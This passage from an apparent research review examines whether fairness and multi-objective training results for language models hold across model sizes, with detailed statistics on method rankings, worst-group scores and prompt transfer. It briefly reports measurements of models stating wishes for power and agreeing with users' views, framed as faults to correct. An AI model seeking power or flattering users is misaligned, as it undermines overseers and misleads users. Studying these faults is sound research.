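The critical size is the model size at which the coupling changes from negative to positive. Amin puts it at 0.12 billion parameters for the OPT family, 1.3 billion for Cerebras and GPT-Neo, 1.7 billion for BLOOM, 3.5 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, whose developers selected their training data more carefully, showed no conflict at any size tested. The critical size varies about 60-fold across the other families, so whether objectives conflict apparently depends on training as well as size.

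The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the precise thresholds suggest. For Pythia, the best-studied family, the 95% confidence interval for the threshold runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. The correlation between the two scores across all eight Pythia models is −0.989, which leaves little room for both to improve together among the largest models. Amin describes OLMo as independent confirmation, but he calibrated his predicted boundary on OLMo's scores.

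He argues that the conflict comes from models being too narrow. His evidence is that the correlation turns positive when he divides both scores by the model's width, though he acknowledges that dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. In a separate test, he found that a wider output layer strengthened the link between the two abilities inside a 1-billion-parameter model.

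The conflict may return in larger models. In six open-weight architectures, the coupling weakens again at 30 to 72 billion parameters. Amin reports a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and GPQA Diamond, which tests science, across 34 frontier models from 10 developers. Neither benchmark measures truthfulness, so this result doesn't extend the original claim to frontier models.

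The two benchmarks can show very little about group preferences. Both have answer keys, so a perfect model would get full marks on both, and any conflict between them must come from the model's limitations. Groups with opposing views have no common answer key. The models were also never trained with more weight on truthfulness, so the coupling describes how the two abilities develop, not how much prioritizing one would reduce the other. The study does support a more modest warning that the sign of a relationship among small models may not hold for large ones.

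### Multi-objective experiments above 30 billion parameters

A direct test would trace the trade-off frontier for a small and a large model from the same family, using the same data and objectives. The 2026 experiments only partly do this. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) trains for five objectives, including correctness and verbosity, but its "larger-scale" tests use models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Canale trained a 72-billion-parameter model, but to fix one problem at a time.

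*UniARM* (2026) traces trade-off frontiers between helpfulness and harmlessness for Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-65B. It leaves both models unchanged and uses a separate reward model to guide their answers during generation. This saves the computation needed to train the large model, but it also means that model's parameters are never adjusted to meet both objectives. The result is closer to evidence about steering a finished model than about group-fair training.

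Commercial models don't fill this gap, because each one shows only a single compromise.

Measuring the frontier at two model sizes would not show whether the larger model has a smaller trade-off if researchers reported only the hypervolume, a standard summary that both *A Tale of Two Problems* and *UniARM* use. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area between the frontier and a fixed reference point. In the earlier table of invented scores, the original model's area, measured from zero, is 3,400. The area is 60% larger, at 5,425, for the model with a better frontier but the same trade-off, and only 5% larger, at 3,560, for the model that cuts the trade-off by four-fifths.

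## Method rankings and worst-group gains that changed with the model

Developers often compare training methods on small models and use the best one on a large model, because running every method at full size would cost too much. This works only if the ranking of methods stays the same as models grow. Researchers do not seem to have tested this for group-fair methods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested it for ordinary training methods on school mathematics and found that the ranking reversed between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

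### Five methods on grade-school math

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and tested them on 1,319 problems held back from training. All the methods ran in the same code with the same optimizer. Five of them are offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of answers:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates the reference solutions.
- DPO and IPO, the losses that group-robust training modified, use pairs of answers, and KTO uses single answers marked good or bad.
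- SimPO also uses pairs but, unlike DPO, IPO and KTO, ignores the starting model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and requires the better one to lead by a fixed margin.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first four columns use strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. The last column uses looser scoring, which takes a number from anywhere in the response.

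| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT is the best offline method and SimPO the worst, almost 16 points behind. At 7 billion, SimPO is the best method tested and SFT the worst. A developer who chose SFT on the strength of the 1.5B results would have gained 0.6 points at 7B, when SimPO offered 10. (A reinforcement-learning method did better still at 1.5B, with 58.0%, but Li did not run it on the two larger models.)

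Li trained all the parameters of the smaller models but used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, for the 7B model. To check whether LoRA, rather than size, caused the reversal, Li also used it at 3B. With LoRA at 3B, SFT scored 18.0%, DPO 16.0% and SimPO 6.9%, the same order as with full training. Li could not run full training at 7B, so LoRA might still have contributed to the reversal at that size.

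In Li's original 3B runs, full training and LoRA gave the same accuracy for SFT (18.04%) and for SimPO (6.90%). Two such different ways of training would rarely agree to the second decimal for two methods out of three, so the check may be weaker than it looks.

Answer format explains part of the reversal. Under the looser rule, DPO leads at 7B and SimPO drops to fourth place, less than a point ahead of SFT. But the looser rule understates SimPO's accuracy, presumably because it sometimes picks out the wrong number. Any answer that passes the strict rule is correct, so SimPO solved at least the 85.8% of problems it passed under that rule. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points and SFT by 5.5, so the order still reverses, but by less than under the strict rule alone.

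Format affects the scores even more at 3B. Before training, the 3B model solved 62.9% of the problems under the looser rule and 10.7% under the strict one. SFT, DPO and SimPO lowered the looser score to between 41% and 44%. The strict 3B scores therefore mostly measure how often the model used the expected format.

Li's results also rest on few independent runs. Li found that a software bug had presented the training data in the same order regardless of the random seed, so most repeated runs were exact copies. After fixing it, Li ran each of the five methods three times at 1.5B, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. At 3B, DPO had two corrected runs, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and the other methods had one each. Li did not repeat the 7B runs. Errors of a few points could easily reorder the top methods at 7B, but SimPO's move from 16 points behind SFT to 9 points ahead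 is too large for the seed alone to explain.

Even a solid reversal on GSM8K would only be a reason for caution about fairness methods, because math problems have an answer key, which disagreements between groups lack. Li's methods also differ in how they learn from answers, not in how they weigh groups. APPA's ranking of aggregation rules might well hold in a larger model, but the paper tests models only up to 3 billion parameters, and Li's ranking still looked stable at that size.

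### How chance lowers a worst-group score

Li also tried 19 alternatives to plain DPO on the 1.5B model, with five runs each. The best averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, which would have passed the usual threshold for significance if tested alone (p = 0.013). But with 19 independent comparisons, there is a 22% chance that at least one differs that much by luck. After correcting for this, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO.

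Picking the best of many methods therefore exaggerates its advantage. A worst-group score involves another selection, because it takes the lowest of several noisy scores. Suppose a model serves eight groups equally well, with a true score of 0.80 for each, and the test measures each score with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard errors below the mean:

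0.80 − 1.42 × 0.02 ≈ 0.772.

Although no group is served worse than the others, the measured worst-group score is about 0.028 too low and the highest score is too high by the same amount, so the test shows a false gap of about 0.057. Dividing the same test questions among more groups makes the error larger because each group's score is based on fewer answers. The worst-group score would be about 0.045 too low with 14 groups, but only 0.006 too low with two.

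This error does not cancel when researchers compare an unequal model with an equal one, so a noisy test can hide a real improvement in the worst-group score. Suppose ordinary training gives seven groups a true score of 0.85 and one group 0.75. The lower group will almost always come last, so the measured worst-group score averages about 0.75. If a group-fair method then brings all eight groups to 0.775, the true worst-group score rises by 0.025, but the measured one averages 0.747, slightly lower than before.

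*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that sampling noise inflates common measures of the performance gap between groups, even when a model performs identically for all of them. It proposes an estimator that corrects for this noise. Evaluators sometimes reduce the noise by leaving out small groups instead, but this can exclude the people most at risk of poor service.

### When the lowest group changes

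In November 2026, Marchenko and Somov measured how much these selections affect the worst-group gains of optimized prompts. An optimizer uses one language model to write new instructions for a task, tries them on another model and keeps the best. In this study, the optimizer tried the instructions on Gemma 3 12B. The three tasks were to recognize toxic comments in English, toxic comments in six languages, and contradictions between sentences. The groups were eight identities mentioned in the English comments, the six languages, and ten genres of text in the contradiction task. A group's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples.

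For the English comments, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst-group score by 0.019. To see how large a gain chance would produce, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test examples thousands of times. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt was better than the original on average, and recorded the largest gain left in each sample. These largest gains averaged 0.027, more than the 0.019 they had observed.

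Most of the prompts noticeably changed how readily the model called a comment toxic. But none significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test, so splitting the results by group did not obscure a general improvement. The lowest-scoring identity also varied between samples. Under the original prompt, comments mentioning white people scored lowest, but they stayed lowest in only 44% of the new samples.

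The multilingual test produced a real gain that the worst-group score did not show. The table shows balanced accuracy for the original prompt and two prompts from the same optimizer.

| Prompt | English | German | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Amharic | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.921 | 0.777 | 0.972 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| Prompt 1 | 0.939 | 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
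| Prompt 2 | 0.942 | 0.755 | 0.968 | 0.766 | 0.845 | 0.776 | 0.755 |

Prompt 1 significantly raised the score for Amharic, originally the worst language, by 0.061. German then became the lowest-scoring language, so the worst-group score rose by only 0.024, which was not significant. Prompt 1 ranks above prompt 2 on the Amharic gain but below it on the worst-group score.

Only part of the Amharic gain came from making the model stricter. With prompt 1, the model caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, up from 60%, but wrongly flagged 29% of harmless ones, up from 16%. Marchenko and Somov compared prompt 1 with one-line edits that only told the model to be more or less strict. With the best of these edits, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of harmless comments but caught only 76% of toxic ones.

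A group-fair training study should report both the minimum score across groups and the score of a fixed group. The minimum shows whether any group is now worse off than the worst-served group was before training, and the fixed group's score shows whether the method helped the people it was supposed to help.

A real gain becomes harder to detect as the number of groups grows. On the contradiction test as a whole, 17 of 22 optimized prompts produced a significant gain. Marchenko and Somov then divided the same examples into ten random groups and compared the lowest group scores. The typical number of significant gains fell to zero, even though the model's answers had not changed. An evaluation with many groups and few questions can therefore miss an improvement that a larger test would detect.

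### The same prompts on two other models

Four of the optimized prompts significantly improved results for the group that had started lowest. Marchenko and Somov ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. The table shows the change in that group's balanced accuracy. Verbatim is one of the ten genres.

| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, Amharic | +0.061 | −0.034 | −0.020 |
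| Prompt 2, Amharic | +0.055 | −0.002 | −0.042 |
| Prompt 3, Verbatim | +0.032 | −0.034 | −0.034 |
| Prompt 4, Verbatim | +0.038 | −0.024 | 0.000 |

None of the gains carried over to the new models, and three of the eight changes were significant losses, all on Verbatim. The original gains more likely came from prompts fitted to mistakes particular to Gemma than from pure luck, because lucky gains should have shrunk toward zero rather than turned into losses.

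The groups that were hard for Gemma were mostly hard for the other two models. On the multilingual test, the six languages had the same order of difficulty for all three models under the original prompt. An auditor could have used Gemma to predict which language the other models would handle worst, but not which prompt would improve results in that language.

Qwen3-235B is about 20 times larger than Gemma 3 12B, but it also comes from a different developer, so the failures can't be attributed to size. The test was also harsher than the one a training method would face, because Marchenko and Somov moved finished prompts to new models without searching again. A developer would rerun the group-fair training on the large model, and that run could adapt to the large model's mistakes. The results are a strong reason to test a prompt before reusing it on another model, but a weaker reason to doubt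 that a training procedure transfers.

### Training examples needed at each size

A method can work at every model size but need far more training at some sizes than at others. Canale measured this in his October 2026 experiments on correcting faults, which used seven sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters). He set the analysis plan before the main runs.

Canale fits the compute needed to reach a target as a power of model size N:

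compute = a · N^α.

The compute needed to process one example is roughly proportional to N, so the number of examples needed scales as N^(α−1). Every model size needs the same number of examples if α is 1, and larger models need fewer if α is below 1.

| Fault | α for compute (95% interval) | Exponent for examples | Examples needed by a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | −1.05 | 9% as many |
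| Risky dispositions | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | −0.52 | 30% as many |

Correcting risky dispositions, such as stated wishes for power, takes more compute in a larger model because each example requires more, but the total compute grows more slowly than model size. The total compute needed to correct false answers hardly changes with model size.

For models with 7B parameters or more, however, α for false answers is 0.63, so a model ten times larger would need 43% as many examples instead of 9%. The interval for α, 0.07 to 1.19, includes the possibility of no saving.

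Canale proves that the saving must shrink like this when the total effort is a sum of several power laws with different exponents. For example, the compute needed to help some groups might be 90 units in the smallest model and grow as N^0.2, while the compute needed to help a more difficult group might start at 10 units and grow in proportion to N.

| Size, relative to the smallest model | Compute for most groups | Compute for the difficult group | Total | Total predicted from the first two sizes |
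|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 143 | 100 | 243 | – |
| 100 | 226 | 1,000 | 1,226 | 589 |

The forecast from the two smaller models is less than half the true total, because the difficult group adds little to the total until the model is large. Real groups may not follow power laws, but a total over all groups could hide this problem in any small-model experiment.

### How common a fault is and how much training it takes

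A fault can become more common in larger models without becoming harder to correct. Before corrective training, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest, mostly because of political questions. Yet the 72B model typically needed no more examples to correct this than small models did. Risky answers were about equally common at every size, between 37% and 48%, but larger models needed fewer examples to stop giving them. False answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, and larger models also needed fewer examples to correct them, though much of that difference arose because they gave fewer false answers before training.

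A large gap between groups in a released frontier model is therefore not evidence that closing it would take a lot of training. A survey of the model's answers measures how common the fault is, but finding out how many examples it takes to fix, and how much average performance falls as a result, requires training the model.

A single run of Canale's largest model, at 72B, was also badly misleading. In that first run, reducing agreement with users to the target took between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than at 32B, which suggested that the problem became much harder to correct at the largest size. Canale then added two runs with other seeds, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. With these runs included, α for models from 7B upward fell from 1.22 to 0.93.

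Repeating the experiment on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters again gave α values below 1: −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions. The 0.30 depends heavily on the smallest model, which lost too much general knowledge during training to meet the target. Without that model, α is 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20 that includes 1, so the advantage of size is no longer clear. Many group-fairness experiments use models almost as small, and a trend that starts from such models may mostly reflect their fragility.

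### Checks for a claim that a group-fair method transfers

These results suggest four checks for anyone who claims that a group-fair method will work on a larger model.

1. Test several sizes from one family, with the same groups, data and scoring. Two sizes aren't enough, because SFT led SimPO at both 1.5B and 3B and the order reversed only at 7B. Canale recommends at least five sizes that span a factor of 100. Report each method's average and worst-group scores at every size.

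2. Repeat each run with different seeds, including at the largest size, and confirm that the seeds really change the training. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Five runs of each reduce it to 1.3. A fairness trade-off of one point would still be hard to detect.

3. Report the score of a fixed group as well as the minimum. The fixed group should be the one that ordinary training serves worst, and researchers should identify it on separate questions. In the example with eight equally served groups, the group that happened to score lowest would rise by about 0.028 on a fresh test even if nobody had changed the model.

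4. Run the method again on a second model from another developer, and run the ordinary method on that model too. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) shows why the second comparison matters. The method has one model write descriptions of demographic groups and their perspectives, which another model uses to predict opinions. Replacing the first model, Mistral-7B, with the larger and newer Qwen3-32B increased the prediction error on GlobalOpinionQA by 0.011. But the method still beat step-by-step prompting that used the same Qwen model. Its advantage over the alternative carried over, while the larger model brought no improvement of its own.
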